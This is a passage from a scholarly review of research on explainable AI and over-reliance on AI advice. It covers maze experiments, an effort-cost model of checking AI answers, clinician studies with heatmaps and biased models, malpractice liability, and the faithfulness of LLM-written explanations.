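In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) argues that cognitive forcing leaves the main problem unsolved because the AI, once it gives its answer, still explains only that answer. A user who favours another option gets no help in assessing it. Contrastive explanations do compare options, but Miller objects that they do so to justify the AI's choice.

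Miller also disputes that slow thinking is always better. Experienced people often use intuition to find likely options and then test them, and in one study of diagnosis in gastroenterology, intuition did better than step-by-step reasoning. A design that suppresses quick judgments could therefore waste an expert's experience. This objection applies less to crowd workers replacing ingredients in meals, who probably had little relevant experience.

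In Miller's alternative, called evaluative AI, the user chooses which options to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against each. Suppose a doctor is examining a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights three likely ones without choosing between them. The doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against it. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way before deciding.

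Miller bases this on research into how people make good decisions. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

The proposal would prevent people from copying a wrong recommendation, but they could still over-rely on the system in other ways. The right diagnosis might not be among the three highlighted options, or the system might misread the lesion's shape and present the mistake as evidence. Withholding the answer is also wasteful when the AI is much more accurate than the user, as with the fake hotel reviews. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made on a large scale, and intends evaluative AI for less frequent, more serious decisions by people who have time to explore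 the options.

The paper contains no experiment. Miller reports that only three people in an audience of more than 100 chose an adviser who gives answers with reasons over one who gives evidence on the listener's own ideas. This shows only what people prefer, and people also preferred the ingredient lists. Miller expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort than recommendations and concedes that people might ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

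Experiments on related designs suggest modest benefits at best. Bansal and colleagues' two-sided explanations did not improve accuracy, although people in that experiment still saw a recommendation. In *AI help me think but for myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared an AI that recommended investments with one that responded to the user's own reasoning. The responsive AI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. The recommending AI took less effort to use. It also gave people more new ideas, probably because an AI that starts from the user's reasoning is less likely to raise options the user has not considered.

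## A maze: the cost of checking an explanation

People may ignore explanations because reading them takes more effort than it seems worth. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues propose this as an alternative to the view that anchoring or misplaced trust causes over-reliance. They argue that people weigh the value of a right answer against the work of getting it, often without noticing.

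### Accepting, checking or working alone

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this weighing in words, but symbols make it easier to follow. Let R be what a right answer is worth to the person, p the chance that the AI is right, and h the chance that the person is right without help. Let e be the effort of doing the task alone and c the effort of checking the AI's answer, both in the same units as R.

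value of accepting = pR

value of working alone = hR − e

value of checking = pR + (1 − p)(hR − e) − c

The last line assumes that a check always reveals whether the AI is right, and that the person does the task alone if the AI is wrong. Checking is therefore better than accepting only when c is less than (1 − p)(hR − e).

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points and the AI is right 80% of the time. On a hard maze, a person working alone is right 85% of the time, and solving it takes 40 points of effort. Checking the AI's route takes 35 points if it is a list of written directions and 5 if it is a highlighted path. On an easy maze, the person is always right, and the effort is 3 points working alone or 2 checking the highlighted path.

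| Situation | Accept | Work alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, written directions | 80 | 45 | 54 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 80 | 45 | 84 |
| Hard maze, written directions, five times the reward | 400 | 385 | 442 |
| Easy maze, highlighted path | 80 | 97 | 97 |

On the hard maze, the path makes checking easy enough that it becomes a better choice than accepting the answer unchecked. A larger reward also makes checking the better choice, even with written directions. On the easy maze, the path makes little difference because the person already has no reason to accept the answer blindly.

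Checking is less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a check on the hard maze would be worthwhile only if it took less than 2.25 points' worth of effort, and even following the highlighted path would take more than that.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version with only two options, accepting and working alone. In the notation above, a person accepts when p is at least h − e/R. On the hard maze this is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45, so someone who would be right 85% of the time alone does at least as well by accepting an AI that is right 45% of the time. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) uses all three options in a computer simulation and treats over-reliance as a population switching from checking to accepting.

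### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only this answer, while others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted path or as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

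The table shows roughly what share of the AI's wrong answers a typical participant accepted. The estimates follow from statistical models in the paper and in an earlier report on some of the same experiments, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The actual averages are probably less extreme, except for the 0%, which the researchers observed.

| Help from the AI | Easy maze | Medium maze | Hard maze |
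|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Under 1% | 20% | 67% |
| Answer and written directions | No reliable difference from answer only | No reliable difference from answer only | 65% |
| Answer and highlighted path | Under 1% | 9% | 27% |
| Answer and path that stops at the wall | Not tested | Not tested | 7% |
| Answer and path that turns blue after the wall | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The first experiment, with 340 people, compared the answer alone with the highlighted path. Over-reliance rose as the mazes got harder. The path reliably reduced it only on hard mazes, where it also made people more accurate. The second experiment added 170 people who saw written directions. They accepted more wrong answers than people with the path on medium and hard mazes, and on hard mazes the directions seem to have been no better than the answer alone.

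For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 31 more people to see how far an obvious explanation could reduce over-reliance. None of the 15 who saw the blue warning accepted a wrong answer. But a system that can colour the illegal part of its route can also detect that the route is illegal and could withhold the answer, so the ordinary highlighted path is the more realistic test.

These three experiments do not prove that people choose how much effort to spend, because a highlighted path also makes errors easier to notice for people who aren't making that choice. The fourth experiment is better evidence because it also varied the pay. In it, 114 people earned one cent for each hard maze they answered correctly in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate as at the higher one, and about 12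 times as high without the path as with it. Making the check easier therefore made more difference than raising the pay fiftyfold.

The fifth experiment measured how much money people would give up for an easier check. Its 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer. The lower offer started at 50 credits and moved after each of five choices towards the amount at which the person would find the two options equally attractive. On medium mazes, people gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted path but only 7 for written directions. In a separate comparison, they gave up about 27 credits for the path on a medium maze and 10 on an easy one. These sums are tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents. Still, someone who planned to accept every answer would have no reason to pay for an explanation, so at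 least some participants probably meant to use it.

The researchers turned to mazes after two attempts with questions about Wikipedia passages, which they stopped early because the effects did not appear to be large. They had expected five paragraphs to take much more effort than one, but many participants just skimmed for key words. This is consistent with the effort account, but it is an explanation made after the fact. The clearest support for that account therefore comes from the mazes, where a wrong explanation always contains a visible mistake.

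### Why a path can be verified and a list of weights cannot

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Finding the way through a large maze can mean exploring many dead ends, but anyone can follow a finished path and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, it is hard to colour a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour, but easy to check a finished colouring.

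If checking is reliable, even a poor AI can help. Someone who is right 80% of the time on their own would reach 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, because they could recognise its few correct answers and ignore the rest.

A list of feature weights usually gives the person no comparable path to follow. SHAP values cannot show the loan officer whether an applicant will repay, because that depends on how all the facts combine and on events that have not happened yet. The officer can check the employment date against a payslip, but this verifies only one input to the prediction.

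Weights sometimes expose an obvious flaw, as when a lung cancer detector relies on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps. AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons, and an answer can be right even when the reason for it is wrong. Someone who rejects a bad explanation must still solve the problem from scratch.

Whether a person can verify an answer depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise is not enough to verify that a film review is positive, because the rest of the review may be critical. Even a path through a maze is not enough if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two.

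On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than Afroogh and colleagues suggest, because a path from a different program would be just as easy to check.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a list of 29 tasks from earlier studies. By their count, explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five tasks, all of which produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and it is unclear whether the explanations helped in those three. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. Their entry for judging fat in meals also omits the similar plates, which made some of the AI's mistakes easy to see.

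An independent measure of verifiability would make the claim easier to test. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes one, based on whether a justification helps people judge if an answer is correct.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to verify than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

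### Mental workload and over-reliance

If the effort account is right, people should accept more wrong answers as decisions get harder, unless the explanation makes checking easy. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 34 people who wore caps that recorded their brain activity (EEG). Participants had six seconds to identify the object in a noisy photograph from four options. After seeing the answer of an AI that was right 80% of the time, they could change their own. In one of two sessions, the AI's answer came with a heatmap.

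The researchers used brain waves recorded during the first answer to classify each decision as low or high in mental workload. When workload was high, the odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of what they were when it was low. Heatmaps had no significant effect in either case. With low workload, people and AI together did better than either alone, but with high workload they did worse than the AI alone.

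Much of this fits the effort account. A heatmap shows where the AI found its evidence, but the person still has to work out whether the blurred shape is a bottle or a chair. However, people who save effort by accepting more advice should accept more good advice as well as more bad, and these participants did not. Zhang and colleagues describe them as more erratic, not as blindly trusting. Extra effort may also not have helped, because looking harder at a blurred photograph may reveal nothing more, whereas a person can solve a large maze by working longer.

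The size of the effect is uncertain because of how the researchers counted over-reliance. If a person's first answer and the AI's were both wrong but different, switching to the AI's answer counted as over-reliance, while keeping the first answer did not count at all. People's first answers are wrong more often on hard photographs, so this rule alone makes their reliance on the AI look worse for those photographs.

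### Changing the reward and the check

Holstein and colleagues tested how payment affected 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. The other two earned three pence, plus a bonus for correct answers when they chose to classify the photograph themselves. One of these groups could earn a three-pence bonus on every photograph, and the other could earn a six-pence bonus, but only when the AI was unsure.

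| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

People responded strongly to the money, as the effort account predicts, but their accuracy barely changed. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people per group. The bonus was part of the problem because it rewarded people for declining the AI's answer even when they agreed with it. Some chose to classify the photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. Both bonuses also made people accept the AI's answer less often on photographs where it was better than they were.

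Other researchers have made checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowd workers whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or call for more research. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and they overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information. They used them less when they also had a written explanation, but still turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. The studies differ in other ways, so convenience may not fully explain the contrast.

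*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that interactive formats helped people detect errors in an LLM's reasoning and finish sooner than with ordinary text. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, feature attributions did not improve accuracy compared with other kinds of help, which is what Fok and Weld would expect. The results for counterfactuals are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's view, because participants found them harder to understand, but they reduced mental effort when the AI was right and improved overall accuracy.

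*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports the result that fits the effort account least well. Participants checked AI-generated answers against a source document. They were faster with either retrieved passages or an LLM's explanations than with the whole document, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones.

A quicker check is therefore not always better. If a check catches only a share d of the AI's errors, its advantage over accepting the answer unchecked falls to d(1 − p)(hR − e) − c. Someone who overestimates d may read a fluent explanation, feel that they have checked the answer, and still accept a mistake.

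### Whether effort and bias conflict

The effort account explains why over-reliance varies so much with the task, the explanation and the pay. People accept almost no wrong answers on easy mazes and most of them on hard ones, which a fixed tendency to follow machines would not predict. Vasconcelos and colleagues also use effort to explain earlier disappointing results. They suggest that the reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study were easy enough to judge without an explanation, while the arguments for the exam questions were too complicated to save much work. On this view, cognitive forcing works by making it take more effort to accept an answer.

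But effort cannot easily explain why some explanations make decisions worse. Bauer and colleagues' investors made worse decisions with explanations than with predictions alone, though they could have skipped any explanation that was not worth reading, which should have left them no worse off than if they had never seen it. Saving effort also does not explain why the estate agents gave less weight to SHAP values that contradicted them, since these took no longer to read than the others. And people with a high need for cognition enjoy effortful thinking, so they should mind checking less, but on hard mazes need for cognition did not reliably change how much the path helped.

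Biases can also distort how people weigh costs and rewards. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, so they may use it even when working alone would be better. The two accounts are compatible insofar as people may respond sensibly to costs and rewards that they have misjudged.

The remaining disagreement is about when to call reliance a mistake. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following a nearly infallible AI is not a mistake even when it fails. The maze experiments measured outcomes, so they show that people respond to effort and rewards, but not that people weigh them correctly.

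A balance that is sensible for the user can be bad for someone else, because R is what a right answer is worth to the person deciding. A loan officer with forty applications to review may gain little from catching one wrong refusal, but the applicant loses the loan if the officer misses it.

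## Clinicians given wrong advice, with and without explanations

When a clinician accepts a wrong answer from an AI, the patient may get the wrong treatment. Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch such answers. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians who see an explanation notice when an AI is using the wrong evidence.

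### Heatmaps on the wrong part of an X-ray

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs could not take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes, and a patient could have more than one. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that were right.

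Each participant diagnosed two patients without help and then six with an AI's rating of each condition. The ratings came from a sound AI for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps as well, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays and then presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, while the sound AI's heatmaps highlighted relevant parts of the lungs.

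Participants were right 73.0% of the time without help. The table shows the change in accuracy with each kind of advice, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Advice | Ratings only | Ratings and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound AI | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased AI, heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have slightly increased the loss or recovered more than half of it. The experiment shows that they did not solve the problem, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

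The heatmaps' apparent benefit was also similar with the sound AI, at 1.5 points. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to tell good advice from bad, the heatmaps should have helped mostly with the biased AI.

The averages give a rough idea of how much bias would cancel the benefit of having an AI at all. If b is the share of patients for whom the advice is biased, the average change in accuracy without heatmaps is:

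change = (1 − b) × 2.9 − b × 11.3

This is zero when b is about 20%. The same calculation gives about 33% with heatmaps, but both figures are uncertain, as the wide confidence intervals show.

### Why the heatmaps did not alert clinicians

Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team considered the heatmaps obvious and expected participants to notice that the AI was behaving incorrectly. But to notice this, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the rating most, see that they lie outside the lungs, and conclude that the rating is worth little. Any hospital doctor knows that pneumonia affects the lungs, but interpreting the colours and using them to judge the rating requires knowledge of AI. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians other than those who treat the patients might have understood the explanations better.

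A heatmap also shows which part of the image the AI relied on, but not what information it took from there. If the heatmap highlights a collar bone, a clinician cannot tell from it that the AI is estimating the patient's age. A clinician who worked this out might even have approved of the AI using age, because pneumonia is more common in old people.

The biased AI mainly led participants to diagnose conditions that patients did not have. Since participants judged each condition separately, they could keep their own correct diagnosis of heart failure and add the AI's incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia, which may have felt like the cautious choice.

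A doctor cannot check the AI's answer by looking at the highlighted spot, as the factory inspectors helped by heatmaps could. A doctor who distrusts the AI's rating must also still work out why the patient cannot breathe.

Specialists have not clearly benefited from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. The neurosurgeons did these conditions in sequence, so practice could also have contributed to the gains.

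In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of breast X-rays, radiologists consulted the heatmap frequently, often before they looked at the AI's suggestion. They made the right diagnosis 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but still made a wrong one 72% of the time when it was incorrect. Error rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Wrong labels and contradictory outcomes

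Wrong advice can mislead doctors even when it comes without an explanation. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* describes a pilot study in which 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing a fictitious AI's opinion. When the opinion was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

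Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 223 physicians to test whether doctors stop following wrong advice from an AI once they see how their patients do. The AI labelled each patient without giving reasons, so the experiments concern advice, not explanations.

The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug of unproven effectiveness. They saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. The AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

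The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for all patients. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The researchers treated the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Experiment 1, high sensitivity | Experiment 1, low sensitivity | Experiment 2, high sensitivity | Experiment 2, low sensitivity |
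|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the AI's labels looked right partly because they influenced which patients physicians treated. Physicians gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared only these overall rates would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, the physician had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients. That was difficult because the average physician treated all but about three of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive.

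The second experiment is stronger evidence that the labels themselves shaped judgment. The physicians' choices could not affect recovery, so both groups recovered at the same rate, but the ratings still differed by 20 points.

The belief that the useless drug worked is a separate mistake, which the AI may not have caused. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, which psychologists call an illusion of causality. Some physicians may also have rated how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting the recoveries expected without the drug. That would give a rating of 70, close to the average rating for highly sensitive patients in both experiments.

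It is less clear that the physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI. Any official-looking label might have had the same effect, and the researchers did not include a group without labels or one with labels from another source. An earlier version of the study with anonymous internet users produced similar results, although the researchers had not emphasised AI in the same way. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not consistently follow its labels more than others did.

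Vinas and colleagues also concede that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the invented disease, and in ordinary practice they learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The researchers' better argument is that the final ratings should have reflected the outcomes.

Even those outcomes were fairly weak evidence against a small difference between the groups. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients who had one label and 17 who had the other. If recoveries were random, the two recovery rates would typically differ by about 14 percentage points. A physician could therefore reasonably have kept some belief in the labels, but would have had more trouble justifying a high rating for the useless drug.

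Bauer and colleagues named the lack of feedback as a limitation of their lending and property experiments. These physicians had immediate feedback on every patient, but it was not enough, partly because their own decisions determined which outcomes they saw. To check such an AI, a hospital would have to compare patients who received the same treatment but different labels.

### When ignoring advice does more harm

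Warning clinicians about bad advice has a drawback if it also leads them to reject good advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found that rejecting good advice was a larger problem than accepting bad advice among people looking for bleeding on brain scans. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026.

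The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, who were medical trainees or doctors from other fields. Each read the same 50 scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI's answer, and once with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time.

Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were unsure. Annotations made such rejections less likely. The annotations also improved performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

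This result depends partly on the AI's accuracy, since 40 of its 50 answers were right. Someone who rejects a quarter of the correct answers makes ten mistakes, as many as someone who follows all ten wrong answers.

Yesil reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as without AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 88% of the time with such advice. But this comparison is a poor measure of what the annotations added, because it combines their benefit with that of a correct answer and leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong. The annotations did not make reading significantly faster.

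These results may differ from Jabbour and colleagues' partly because a doctor can check an annotation against the scan. If it marks a possible bleed that the doctor missed, the doctor can look again and perhaps see it. A scan without a bleed has nothing to mark, which may be why annotations helped most on scans with one. The two experiments also tested different things. Gaube and colleagues found that annotations helped people accept correct advice, while Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps helped them reject advice from a biased AI.

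Explanations have also had favourable results in skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an AI gave written reasons for its diagnosis and marked the relevant regions of the image. Dermatologists trusted it more than an ordinary AI and were more confident in their diagnoses. Greater confidence is useful only if the diagnoses are right, however, and wrong advice also made the general practitioners more confident. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy (2025)*, reported that explainable AI improved accuracy as well.

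Primary care doctors did not benefit in the same way. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 153 of them and 623 lay people. The same research found that lay people were more easily misled by fluent explanations. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the doctors did best when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and less well when they were shown similar images, heatmaps or written reasons. Lay people became more accurate with every kind of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. People also relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view.

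Dermatologists may be able to assess explanations that primary care doctors can only accept or ignore. That would explain why the studies' results differ, but the studies also used different systems and tasks, so expertise may not be the cause.

### The AI's record on similar cases

HospiMedica also reports that the AI did better than people when signs of skin disease were subtle, while people did better when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant objects. If a doctor knew which kind of case they had, they could decide whether to rely on the AI without knowing how it reached its answer.

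In a 2026 experiment with 272 participants, Wang tried to provide this knowledge by showing people the AI's record on similar past cases. This improved their decisions, but they did not report understanding the AI any better.

A record of this kind can be more useful than an overall accuracy figure. Suppose an AI is right for 90% of patients under 80 but only 40% of older ones, who make up a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 80%. A doctor who is right 73% of the time with both groups would do best, knowing only the overall figure, to accept every answer. A doctor who sees the record for similar patients can follow the AI for the younger group and ignore it for the older one:

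accuracy = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 73% = 87%

This doctor does not need to know that the AI is inferring age from bone density. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps contained a clue to the cause of the error, but the decision depends on the error's effect, which a record would show.

Such results challenge the assumption that users must understand an AI better before they can rely on it well. One reply is that the record does improve their mental model, because it helps them predict when the AI will be wrong. People may also fail to notice what they have learned. Self-ratings were a poor guide to understanding in Chromik and colleagues' lending experiment, so the mental models of Wang's participants may have changed even though their reports did not. Asking people to predict the AI's errors on new cases would be more informative.

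If the reply is right, designers could limit the intended model to where the system is reliable and leave out how it works. This would be enough for many decisions about individual patients, but it would not help an engineer repair the AI or a patient contest a decision.

A record also has practical weaknesses. Someone must find out the true outcomes of past cases and decide which cases count as similar. If the system groups patients by symptoms and ignores age, the doctor in the example will see a reassuring 80%. If it defines similarity too narrowly, too few cases remain to estimate accuracy precisely. An AI that was right on seven of ten similar cases could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. For a new kind of patient, there may be no record at all.

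### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

A doctor who correctly judges that an AI is probably wrong may still have a legal reason to follow it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors decided malpractice cases against radiologists. The main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 and had more than 1,300 participants, according to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025).

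In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had detected the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed it. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, told Brown University that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

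These verdicts reward agreement with the AI whether it reports an abnormality or not. The pressure is probably strongest when it does. Let q be the chance that the AI's warning is right, M the cost to the doctor of dismissing a correct warning, and F the cost to the doctor of following up a false one. A doctor who considered only these costs would dismiss the warning only if:

q < F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 49 times F, the doctor should dismiss the warning only when it has less than a 2% chance of being right. F may be very small, because the patient and the insurer bear most of the cost of an unnecessary scan. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious. An explanation that convinces the doctor a warning is probably false will not change the decision unless it also changes the balance between M and F.

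Jurors can reasonably treat an ignored warning as evidence of carelessness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI gives false warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a brain bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 49 healthy patients. Only 27% of its warnings are correct, so a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right, but the jury sees only a case in which the dismissal was wrong. In the experiments, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

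In a 2026 follow-up with the brain bleed case, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The radiologist's conclusion was equally wrong in both cases. Reviewing every scan twice takes time that many radiologists do not have, and a second look done mainly for the record may not improve the diagnosis.

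The evidence comes from people judging invented cases, and there are few real precedents for how courts will treat AI in radiology. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association is nevertheless calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure could give juries the error rates that made mock jurors more lenient, and give doctors better grounds for disagreeing with the AI.

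## Written explanations from large language models

LLMs will write fluent reasons for almost any answer, such as a diagnosis or a loan decision. People need training to read SHAP values or the colours of a heatmap, but not to read these explanations. SHAP calculates its values from the AI's outputs by a fixed rule, whereas an LLM writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word. Even when the same model has just given the answer, as is often the case, its explanation may not report what produced that answer.

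*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation of why an answer is right from an explanation of how the model arrived at it. LLMs normally give the first kind. But many of the 16 people the researchers watched using ChatGPT took its reasons as a fairly faithful account of how it reached its answer, particularly if it explained step by step or cited sources. One participant who knew more about LLMs objected that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

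The same study shows how easily an LLM can argue for a right or a wrong answer. To prepare a later experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and got a fluent paragraph each time. The researchers had chosen both answers, so neither paragraph could describe how the model had arrived at one.

### Whether written reasons reflect the model's process

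Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model's computation from its plausibility, which is how coherent people find it, and from its usefulness. People can find an explanation coherent even when it is not faithful.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test of faithfulness in which researchers add a detail to the prompt and see whether the answer changes. A faithful explanation mentions the detail if, and only if, it changed the answer. Suppose an LLM recommends approving a loan, then recommends refusing it once the researcher adds that the applicant lives in a rural area. If the explanation cites the applicant's debts, which are the same in both versions, but not the rural area, it is unfaithful. An LLM cannot pass the test by listing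 every detail, because it must also leave out those that made no difference.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a form of forward simulation with AI systems in place of people. These systems predicted how an LLM would behave, with and without its written explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every LLM tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best LLMs, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, enough to raise accuracy from 70% to about 80%, for example. So written explanations contain information about the model, but they leave a lot out.

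Making an explanation more convincing can make it less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether LLMs could edit a text in a way that changed their own decision about it. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompts that guided the model with a rationale led to smaller edits that were closer to what people considered relevant, but those edits were less likely to change the decision, which made them less faithful explanations of it.

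The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing measures of faithfulness do not suit LLMs, partly because asking for an explanation can change how well the model answers.

An explanation's faithfulness may matter less for a single decision if people can check the argument for themselves. Most experiments with users have measured such decisions.

### Puzzles in pictures and puzzles in words

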